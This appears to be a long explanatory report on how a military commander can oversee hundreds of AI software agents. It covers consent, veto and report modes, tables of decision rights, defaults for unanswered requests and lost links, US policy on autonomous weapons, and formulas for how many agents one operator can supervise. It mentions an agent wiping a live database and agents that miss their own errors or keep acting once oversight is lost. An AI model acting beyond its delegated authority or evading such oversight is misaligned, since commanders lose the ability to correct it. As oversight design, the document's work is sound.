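# How a commander can supervise hundreds of military software agents: who decides what, and which requests reach a human

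## Why human attention runs short when agents multiply

A military software agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps without instructions for each one. It can act through other systems, such as a supply database, a radio network or the computer that aims an air-defence gun. Most agents today are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to which engineers have added tools, memory and planning loops, as War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* explains. An agent assigned to keep a brigade's vehicles fuelled could read the fuel reports, find that one company will run dry by evening, pick a truck and a route, book both and send the driver the order. It might do this days after a person set the task.

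The crew of a remotely piloted vehicle makes the decisions, and the machine carries them out over a radio link. Lynch, Banks and colleagues note in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that a surveillance drone often takes a crew of two, a pilot and someone who watches the video. The largest armed drones of the early 2000s needed several people each. A force that wants to fly ten more such aircraft at once needs ten more crews.

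Agents loosen that link between machines and people. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the human's new job as supervisory control, in which a person deals with the machine only now and then. The supervisor plans a task, gives it to the computer, watches for errors, steps in when the plan ends or the computer needs help, and learns from the result. Air traffic controllers already work much like this, and one controller can handle many aircraft because the pilots do the flying.

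Human attention runs short because each agent works alone for a while but eventually needs a human to decide something. As agents are added, the same few people receive more requests per hour.

### Who decides and who asks

The commander is the person who holds the authority to act and decides how much of it to delegate. A request is a message in which an agent asks a human for a decision, and an operator is a person who answers requests on the commander's behalf. The commander's authority is divided into decision rights, each covering a given kind of decision, which the commander, an operator or an agent can hold.

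Suppose an evacuation agent is authorized to choose the road an ambulance takes, but only the commander can send a helicopter to a landing site under fire. When only the helicopter will do, the agent sends the commander a request because it lacks the authority to decide. It may also ask about a decision it is authorized to make, because it has too little information or a mistake would do too much harm.

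One reason to keep some rights in human hands is accountability. The War on the Rocks essay, whose author runs dozens of agents as a hobby, argues that a person who takes orders becomes answerable for carrying them out and software does not, so commanders must own every authority and every risk. Another reason is that agents make mistakes. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Illia Pashkov, founder of the firm SINT Labs, cites a company whose agent wiped a live database and warns that agents cannot tell when they are going wrong unless they are built carefully. An agent that misses its own mistake won't ask a human about it, so operators also need some time to check agents that have sent no requests.

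### Consent, veto and report

A commander can assign one of three modes to each kind of decision. The European Defence Agency's working group on uncrewed vessels made nearly the same division in its scale of control, which Lynch and colleagues reproduce. The table lists the scale's names beside the more familiar phrases about "the loop".

| Mode | What the agent does | If nobody answers in time | Nearest "loop" phrase | Level for uncrewed ships |
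|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Acts only after a human approves | It holds, or falls back on a safe action set beforehand | In the loop | Directed |
| Veto | Announces an action and carries it out unless a human stops it in time | The action goes ahead | On the loop | Delegated |
| Report | Acts within set limits and tells a human afterwards | The action has already happened | Out of the loop, roughly | Monitored |

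The third column lists the default action, which is what the agent does if nobody answers in time. It matters most when operators are busy, because overload has a different effect in each mode. In consent mode, agents stand idle and trucks wait. In veto mode, the deadline passes and unexamined actions go ahead, while everything appears to run smoothly. In report mode, the reports pile up unread.

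An MIT experiment by Mitchell and colleagues showed part of this trade-off. One person at a time supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a list of targets within a time limit. The researchers varied how much the computer helped. The highest level of help, a form of veto mode called management by exception, gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of events, and less came from giving commands or from drones waiting in the queue. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that there is a clear upper limit on the vehicles one person can supervise. A 2005 experiment with four simulated aircraft is weak evidence of where that limit lies for today's agents. But better software does not remove the cause they identified, which is that operators need to know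 what is going on before they can decide anything.

The table simplifies the loop phrases. They became common through *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on armed robots. It used "in the loop" for weapons that need a human command to select targets and deliver force, "on the loop" for those that a human can override, and "out of the loop" for those that act with no human input or interaction. Report mode does not quite fit "out of the loop", because a human sets the limits beforehand and hears about the action later. The ship scale has a separate top level, "autonomous", for a vessel that acts without notifying anyone. *Principles into Practice* offers "after the loop" for human review once an operation is over, which is closer to report mode.

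Official terms can also mislead. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched the terms in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to the loop phrases. A weapon with a human on the loop was a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", but "autonomous weapon system" covered both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so a reader cannot infer from the broader term that nobody is able to stop the weapon.

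In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should drop the phrases. One of his objections is that whether someone is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, manages a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. A driver using it is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. DiNapoli also objects that the phrases set no standard for the quality of human involvement, so someone who approves every request without reading it is still "in the loop".

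Assigning a mode to each kind of decision, instead of to a whole system, answers much of the first objection. In October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran four ground robots as a team at Fort Knox. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that they moved and detected targets on their own but could not fire until a human approved. Firing was in consent mode and movement was not, so it would be pointless to ask whether the system as a whole had a human in the loop. The second objection still stands, because a human can give the approval that consent mode requires without thinking about it.

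### What armed forces run in late 2026

The most prominent American project is Agent Network, which the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War) unveiled on 25 June 2026. According to the department's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The release also states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The contractors include Palantir, whose Maven Smart System already handles much of the Pentagon's targeting analysis, and a newer firm, Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists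 military decision-making and predictive targeting as the first uses. Soldier Systems reported in November 2026 that the office in charge had changed its name from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office.

By the department's account, then, Agent Network runs in consent mode for targets. That account covers the choice of a target and the strike, but not how much the agents shape the choice by deciding which findings become options. If options arrive within seconds, the slow step is the commander's reading of them.

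Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks for the US Army, has gone further in organising agents as a workforce. Its Task Force Lexington began building agents in April 2026, each trained for a job that humans in the cyber force also do, such as data engineer or network analyst. By August, 17 teams of agents were scanning the Pentagon's network every day, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*. In October the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all the agents' work still had a human in the loop. A board within the command decides which tasks agents may later do unsupervised. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Eubank saying that every machine team checks in with the human team daily.

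Eubank also said an agent could finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months, Ceder reported for Military Times. At that pace, each daily check has to cover about three months of an officer's output. Nobody reads that much in a day, so the humans are presumably looking at summaries or samples. Other units report smaller gains with the same effect. An agent cut the time needed to write a spot report, a short account of an event, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The officials who receive these reports gain time to respond, but their reading speed does not rise 13-fold to match the faster writing.

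Much larger counts of agents have been reported, but they are weaker evidence of strain on human attention than they seem. TechRadar's *Le Pentagone déploie plus de 20 000 agents IA par semaine* reports that Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 agents for themselves in under five weeks. The agents draft reports and go through financial documents on unclassified networks. They ran about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent, and each session had its own user. The attention available grows with the number of users, so nobody has to supervise thousands of agents at once. However, a defence intelligence official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

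Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command does not exist yet, but it is meant to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, a new command of this kind needs legislation, but the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The memo also sets a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the services on career fields in robotics. This deadline is the most relevant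 to the shortage of human attention, because somebody has to recruit and train the operators.

### How close anyone has come to one person over hundreds

As of early December 2026, no public source shows one commander running hundreds of agents across logistics, evacuation and fires (the military term for using weapons such as guns and missiles). Public sources show only drone demonstrations and one unfinished competition.

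In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software that would let people direct a fleet of different unmanned vehicles in plain language, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Evaluators are testing, among other things, whether each entry reduces the operator's workload. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported in November that the results would come out only when the competition ends.

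Swarm Aero says one operator could manage 35 of its large Gamera drones, according to Chip.pl's *Jeden operator i 35 latających kolosów. Gamera chce zastąpić legendarne wojskowe uzbrojenie* (2026). Another American firm, Swarm Defense Technologies, has flown 1,000 small drones under a single operator as a proposed shield against air attack. The drones can take off, fly in complex formations without colliding, and land, but they cannot yet intercept anything, according to OBOZ.UA's *В США показали концепцию воздушного щита из 1000 дронов*. In December 2021, DARPA reported on a research experiment with more than 300 air and ground robots, according to Centrum.cz's *Sestřelit jeden nestačí. Roje dronů ukazují děsivou podobu války budoucnosti*.

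The thousand-drone flight is weak evidence about supervision, because a formation follows one instruction and the operator doesn't have to handle separate problems from each drone. An operator's workload depends on the number of requests and the time each one takes. Three hundred agents on unrelated tasks could easily be harder to supervise than a thousand drones in formation.

### A command post with 300 agents

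No force has published request rates for a mixed group of agents, so the rates here come from an invented command post, and all its figures are illustrative. Of its 300 agents, 200 handle logistics (moving fuel, ammunition and spare parts), 60 handle casualty evacuation (matching wounded soldiers to vehicles and hospitals), and 40 handle defensive fires, which here means shooting down incoming drones, missiles and shells.

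| Agents (illustrative figures) | Number | Requests from each agent | Time to answer one request | Requests per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 200 | One every 2 hours | 60 seconds | 100 |
| Casualty evacuation | 60 | One every 2 hours | 120 seconds | 30 |
| Defensive fires, quiet | 40 | One every 4 hours | 20 seconds | 10 |
| Defensive fires, under attack | 40 | Six an hour | 20 seconds | 240 |

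In a quiet hour the post receives 140 requests, only 10 of which concern weapons. Under attack it receives 370 an hour, including 240 from the 40 fires agents. Someone who saw the post only on a quiet day might staff it mainly for logistics and assign too few people to air defence.

The illustrative rates also make the operators' job look easier than it would be, for two reasons. First, they are averages, but real requests bunch together, because one destroyed bridge can send dozens of logistics agents looking for a new route in the same minute. Second, they hold the evacuation rate at 30 an hour during an attack, when the number of wounded would almost certainly push it up.

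## Deciding which decisions agents may make alone

The invented command post can cut its 140 requests an hour by letting agents make more decisions without asking. (All figures for the post are illustrative.) Operators would have more time for the remaining requests, but some mistakes will go through with nobody watching. The commander can settle this trade-off in advance with a table of decision rights. Each row lists one kind of decision, who may make it, in which mode, and what the agent does if nobody answers.

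### Building the table

The commander's staff can build the table in six steps:

1. List the kinds of decision that the agents will face. "Logistics" is too broad for a row, because it covers both a truck's detour and the loss of a unit's ammunition reserve. If the commander would want to treat two cases differently, they need separate rows.
2. Rate each kind of decision on four points: the worst harm that a wrong choice could plausibly do, how long someone could still reverse it, how long the decision can wait, and the agent's record on decisions of the same kind.
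3. Choose consent, veto or report mode.
4. Name the human who holds the right, by post, and a deputy who takes over if that person is asleep, busy or dead. In report mode the agent holds the right, so the table names the human who set its limits and answers for the results.
5. Set two default actions, one for an operator who does not answer over a working link and one for a link that is down.
6. Set a date or an event, such as a move to new ground, after which the commander must review the row.

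A commander can choose a starting mode for each decision by how much harm it could do and whether it can be undone. A decision that could kill someone and can't be undone starts in consent mode. One that could do little harm and can be undone starts in report mode, and most others start in veto mode.

Whether that mode can work then depends on the time available. Suppose an evacuation operator needs 90 seconds to get to a request and 120 seconds to answer it (illustrative figures). Consent mode works only for decisions that can wait at least three and a half minutes. If a veto window is shorter than that, it works like report mode, because most actions will go ahead before anyone has looked at them. If a dangerous decision cannot wait, the commander can reserve an operator for it, forbid it, or let the agent make it within narrow limits.

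The Pentagon's software rules already sort decisions by harm in this way. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, AI-written code goes through the same kind of review and security testing as human-written code. Changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions also need human approval, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain accountable for the code in both cases.

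An agent's record is easy to overrate. If operators have checked *n* of its decisions and found no errors, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. At an error rate of *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 100 clean decisions are compatible with an error rate of 3%, and 300 with a rate of 1%. At a 1% error rate, the post's logistics agents would average one mistake an hour if they made 100 decisions an hour. The formula also assumes that future decisions will resemble the checked ones, which is doubtful in a war. A good record should therefore loosen a row by at most one mode, from consent to veto or from veto to report.

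### Six rows for the command post

The first table gives the ratings for two decisions from each of the post's three groups of agents.

| Decision (all figures illustrative) | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Time available | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics: send a fuel truck by another cleared road | Fuel arrives late | Yes, for most of the trip | 10 minutes | 600 checked, 2 errors |
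| Logistics: give one unit's ammunition reserve to another | A unit runs out in combat | Only until the trucks unload | 2 hours | 40 checked, 3 errors |
| Evacuation: pick a hospital for a patient in stable condition | The hospital has no suitable surgeon | Yes, but the patient loses time | 10 minutes | 500 checked, 4 errors |
| Evacuation: send a helicopter to a landing site under fire | Death of the crew and patients | No | 15 minutes | 6 checked, no errors |
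| Fires: aim a gun at an incoming object without firing | The gun faces the wrong way | Yes, within seconds | Seconds | 900 tests, 5 errors |
| Fires: shoot at an aircraft that nobody has identified | Death of a friendly crew | No | 1 minute | Tests only |

The helicopter agent's clean record is very weak evidence that it is reliable. The record covers only six decisions, so an error rate of up to 39% is still plausible under the exact formula, and landings under fire are too rare for the record to grow quickly. The second table shows which decision rights each rating gives an agent.

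| Decision (all figures illustrative) | Mode | Who holds the right | If nobody answers | If the link is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another road for a fuel truck | Report | Agent; the logistics officer answers for it | The agent needs no answer | Uses the last list of cleared roads for 2 hours, then stops the trucks at the nearest depot |
| Ammunition reserve | Consent | Commander, then deputy | The reserve stays; the request goes to the deputy after 20 minutes | The reserve stays |
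| Hospital for a stable patient | Veto, 5-minute window | Evacuation operator, then shift leader | The patient goes to the hospital the agent picked | The patient goes to the nearest hospital that last reported free beds |
| Helicopter under fire | Consent | Commander, then deputy | The crew stands ready; the request goes to the deputy after 2 minutes | The right passes to the helicopter's captain |
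| Aiming a gun | Report | Agent; the air-defence officer answers for it | The agent needs no answer | Keeps aiming |
| Shooting at an unidentified aircraft | Consent | Air-defence officer, then deputy | Holds fire and sounds the alarm | Holds fire and sounds the alarm |

The helicopter row shows that a person can still make the decision when the link to the command post is lost. The captain is beside the aircraft, knows the crew and will share the risk, and is therefore a better substitute for the commander than the agent.

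### Why a wrong default can undo a sound mode

Suppose the staff worry about casualties waiting and change the helicopter's default to "go" after ten minutes without an answer. The row is still labelled "consent", but an unanswered request now launches the helicopter, so in practice the decision runs in veto mode. If the same default applies when the link is down, nobody can stop the flight or even learn of it. The opposite mistake is to make the hospital agent wait for an answer, which turns veto mode into consent mode and leaves stable patients sitting in ambulances whenever the operators are busiest.

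Defaults take effect most often during an attack, when the post's requests rise from 140 to 370 an hour (illustrative) and more go unanswered. An enemy can also trigger them on purpose by jamming the radio. Jamming removes the human from the decision if agents have more freedom when the link is down, and it stops the fuel and the ambulances if agents stop work instead. The staff should therefore assume that the enemy knows every default and work out what the enemy could gain by triggering each one.

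Either default for the unidentified aircraft is risky. Holding fire lets an enemy fly drones in under cover of the jamming, while shooting endangers friendly crews whose radios are jammed. The table's default is to hold fire, because the people at the post can take cover and a friendly pilot cannot.

An agent must also be able to carry out its lost-link default without outside help. Many agents rely on a model that runs in a distant data centre, and the War on the Rocks essay warns that an enemy can cut or corrupt the connection to it. When such an agent loses its link, it loses its model as well as its operator, so its default must be a simple rule stored on the vehicle, such as "stop at the nearest depot".

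Instructions also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible for what it hits. An approval should therefore expire after a set time or when the situation it was based on changes. That is why the fuel agent may rely on its list of cleared roads for only two hours.

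A question can also go up the chain of command when nobody answers it in time. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the paperwork that puts counter-drone weapons into service. It gives each approval an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an office has not replied within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and commanders are to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules on firing, and Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). But a command post can use the same method with deadlines of minutes, as long as the deputy is not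 already overloaded with the same requests.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when deciding to use force. According to Just Security, those who authorise and operate these weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine.

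The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. The directive also does not require an operator to control a weapon constantly or approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It regulates such weapons but does not ban them, and it treats the defence of bases and ships against fast attacks separately.

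A Pentagon official made a stronger claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That does not fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, though it may well describe American practice. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has never said directly that it has none.

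One of the directive's rules, dating from 2012, covers lost communications links. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. If an unmanned platform carries such a weapon and communications fail, the weapon must not start choosing its own targets. The command post's last row follows the same principle.

A weapon's technical ability does not determine its mode. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which would mean veto mode. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, which is consent mode.

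The directive covers weapons, so it would not apply to the 260 of the command post's 300 agents that handle logistics and evacuation (illustrative figures). Just Security says it is unclear how the directive applies to agents that only propose courses of action to a commander.

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires a review every year after that, to ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared in public by early December. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Veto mode would meet that definition, and so would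 report mode if the reports arrive in time to correct something. If the new directive adopts this definition, commanders will have no added duty to approve anything beforehand.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack, is moving in the same direction. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, but Bloomberg News reviewed the text and described it in a report carried by NDTV. The revision says a human starts the action in current systems, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such a system would run in veto mode if the person monitoring it had the time and means to stop an action, and otherwise in report mode. The revision adds that the speed of war and progress by adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

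These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are a forecast and do not give commanders any new permission today. The document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but supplies none, and it holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

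Congress may set firmer limits. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have a way for operators to step in or end an attack, a fail-safe that returns manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's prospects were uncertain.

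No treaty specifies what level of judgment is appropriate. The United States and Russia got a draft UN framework to drop a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an IANS summary of a Washington Post story. At talks in Geneva in November, nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, but any decision needed everyone's agreement, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The countries settled for two more years of work on proposals that may be voluntary, as Mother Jones reported in *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Until one of these efforts produces something more precise, American commanders have to decide for themselves what level of judgment is appropriate in each row.

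### How Army Cyber Command qualifies its agents

Army Cyber Command says it gives each agent a work role and a job qualification record, which tracks what someone in that role has shown they can do. The staff of Task Force Lexington train the agent to the same standard as a human, then send it on a mission while a human watches. When it makes a mistake, they teach it the right method and retrain it, Eubank explained in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Before agents work on the Army's real network, they practise in a sandbox, a closed environment where errors do no damage, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

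The command decides separately how much freedom a trained agent gets. Eubank said in August that its leaders meet every day to set limits on the agents and discuss whether a human or an agent should be responsible for each risk. At the time, humans were responsible for all of them, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command's governance board rules on one task at a time, starting with routine work that agents already do with humans watching, as Ceder reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). The command plans to loosen the limits gradually as agents prove reliable.

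An Army programme called Project Griffin shows how a looser arrangement could work. Its agents are meant to detect intruders on Army networks and act against them within limits set by human operators, according to MeriTalk. The agents would be in report mode if they act without waiting for approval. US Cyber Command, which directs military cyber operations across the services, is also testing different levels of oversight. But Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that one of the command's officials ruled out releasing any tool with the human out of the loop.

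Training agents to a human standard has a weakness. A person who can do the hard parts of a job can usually do the easy parts, but this is not true of agents. The War on the Rocks essay cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A board that rules on each task separately is therefore safer than one that certifies an agent for a whole role. Retraining also makes an agent's record less reliable, because the humans checked decisions made by the earlier version. The count of clean decisions should start again after a substantial change.

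People must also keep an agent's record up to date after deployment. Otherwise the agent keeps the mode it was given on the basis of its early record, even if its work gets worse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects for an October 2026 report. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon division that helps such teams follow its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

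### Three positions on delegation

The War on the Rocks essay proposes that commanders treat agents as subordinates under mission command, the philosophy in which its author trained. A commander plans centrally and states what an operation must achieve (the commander's intent), and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The case for extending this to agents is that armies have long had too few commanders to approve everything their soldiers do, and soldiers out of contact have always had to act on what they understood the commander to want. A commander with 300 agents has the same problem. The essay also proposes that commanders qualify agents on real missions and run them on models that their own units control, so that the units can examine and retrain them. Its evidence is the author's own agents, which hunt for underpriced computer hardware day and night, even when nobody can reach him.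 They show that agents can work from intent, but only on a task where a mistake costs nothing more than money.

His rule that the commander is accountable for every risk is clear, but it is harsher than the rule for commanding people. A soldier who commits a crime against orders bears at least part of the blame, whereas a commander of agents would be solely responsible whenever one interpreted an instruction oddly. This is fair only if the commander has limited what the agents can physically do, so that even a bad interpretation causes no more harm than the commander had accepted.

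Command through intent lets agents keep working towards a known goal when links fail, but they may still pursue it after the situation has changed. Kill switches are one of the proposed safeguards, but a remote one is useless once the link is down. A timer that stops the agent unless someone renews its orders would still work.

Others want a human to approve every consequential act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions require a conscience. There is also a practical argument for approval, which is that agents built on one model can share its flaws. Forty of them might misread the same aircraft in the same way within a second, which forty human gunners would seldom do. When an act is irreversible,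 approval is the last chance to stop it.

This position is strongest on accountability, because it identifies a person who had the authority to refuse. It achieves little if approval has become a formality or rests on bad information. Early in the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The military had reportedly labelled the building a military facility because its data were out of date. If a human was in the loop, as the Pentagon says one always is, that person did not catch the error.

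When communication links fail, an agent that needs approval must stop before its next consequential act. Humans can avoid this by approving some acts in advance. According to Just Security, operators in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 selected the groups of targets, and the drones could adjust their flight and strike even after losing the radio signal. Advance approval suits targets such as parked aircraft, but nobody can approve in advance the rescue of a soldier who has not yet been wounded. "Consequential" can also cover too many decisions, because a late fuel delivery may kill people as surely as a bad shot. If a commander sends every such decision to a human, requests soon return to 140 an hour (an illustrative figure).

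Supporters of full autonomy where speed demands it argue that if an attack will be over before anyone can read a request, consent mode amounts to a decision not to respond, and the people under attack suffer the consequences. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* reports that Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, said the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries work at machine speed. Weapons could already act without human approval in the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own.

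Accountability then rests with whoever switched the system on and set its limits. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS held the human operator and the chain of command responsible, not the software. This is persuasive when the limits are narrow enough for the person who set them to foresee roughly what the system will do, as when a gun is allowed to shoot down incoming shells over one base for one night. Nobody can foresee even that much after letting drones attack "any armoured vehicle" across a province for a week.

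If such a system loses its link, it keeps running at the same speed and nobody can stop it, so the limits on area, type of target and duration have to be built into the machine. The argument from speed also applies to fewer decisions than its supporters sometimes suggest. An agent can propose a warehouse as a target in seconds, but the commander can still take an hour to decide. Among the six rows, only aiming a gun has to happen within seconds, and a mistake there does little harm.

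The difficult decisions are those that must be made quickly and can't be undone, such as whether to shoot at something that may be a shell or a friendly helicopter. For these, the commander uses judgment hours earlier, when deciding where a gun may fire, at what, and until when.

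## Working out how many agents one operator can supervise

The commander needs enough operators to make the decisions that the table of decision rights assigns to humans. Researchers who study people controlling several robots call the number of machines one person can supervise acceptably the fan-out. They estimate it from neglect time (NT), which is how long an agent can work acceptably before it needs a human again, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator then spends on it.

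### From two times to a number

Suppose a logistics agent sends a request every 7,200 seconds (two hours) and an operator takes 60 seconds to answer it (illustrative figures). The agent works alone for the other 7,140 seconds. In that time the operator can answer 119 other agents, one after another, and be back when the first one asks again. The fan-out is therefore 120. In general:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

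The 1 stands for the agent the operator is helping at that moment. At the invented command post, the results of this calculation differ widely between groups.

| Agents (all figures illustrative) | Time from one request to the next | Interaction time | Fan-out | Agents at the post | Fully busy operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 7,200 s | 60 s | 120 | 200 | 1.67 |
| Casualty evacuation | 7,200 s | 120 s | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
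| Defensive fires, quiet | 14,400 s | 20 s | 720 | 40 | 0.06 |
| Defensive fires, under attack | 600 s | 20 s | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |

During an attack, the number of fires agents one operator can supervise falls from 720 to 30, even though the software and the operator are the same. A supplier's claim about how many agents one person can run therefore means little unless the supplier also states the request rate.

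A neglect time of two hours may be too long to assume for today's agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. If an agent ran for ten one-minute steps between one-minute interventions, the fan-out would be 11. The staff have to measure the demand for human attention directly for each kind of agent, because an agent's accuracy doesn't show how much attention it will need. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

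### What waiting does to the number

The basic formula describes an operator who notices every problem at once and never has two agents asking at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that agents spend waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the logistics agent waits 60 seconds for attention, its fan-out falls from 120 to about 60. The same wait cuts the fan-out of a fires agent under attack from 30 to 8, which is a proportionally larger drop because its requests take less time to answer. All these figures are illustrative.

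Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from 12 people in the four-drone simulation described earlier, each of whom had one of four levels of computer help. Operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve a drone's problem once they turned to it. Drones that queued behind another drone waited 35 seconds. The delay averaged 264 seconds when the operator had not realised a drone needed help. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of help. The 36% drop came in veto mode, which gave the operator 30 seconds to object.

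Only three people used each level of help, so the percentages are rough, but one result is still a useful warning to designers. At the level where the software pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them, operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

When an agent sends a request, the operator can see that it needs help, so a good alarm should remove much of the longest delay, except when the agent hasn't noticed its own mistake. The staff can apply the researchers' method to their own logs to find out which kind of delay they have. If the operator was busy with another agent while a request waited, the cause was a queue, and more operators would shorten the wait. If the operator was idle, the cause was inattention or a poor display.

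The revised formula penalizes queues too heavily. It counts every second that an agent waits against the operator, even when the operator is using that time to help another agent. A fuel truck that loses one minute every two hours is barely delayed, and halving the number of logistics agents per operator to avoid that delay would waste staff.

### Agents that can wait and agents that cannot

When agents can wait, the total amount of work limits how many one operator can supervise, because requests that arrive in a busy minute can queue until a quieter one. Waiting is even less of a problem if the agent has something else to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a study of several agents competing for one person's answers, notes that an agent can continue with other parts of its task after asking. For example, a fuel agent could plan tomorrow's deliveries while an operator considers today's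 route.

An agent that cannot wait needs a free operator at the moment it asks, so the limit depends on how many agents ask at once. Telephone engineers have long used a formula for this problem, known as Erlang B. If *a* is the average number of requests that would be in progress at any moment and *c* is the number of operators, the share of requests that find nobody free is:

(aᶜ / c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

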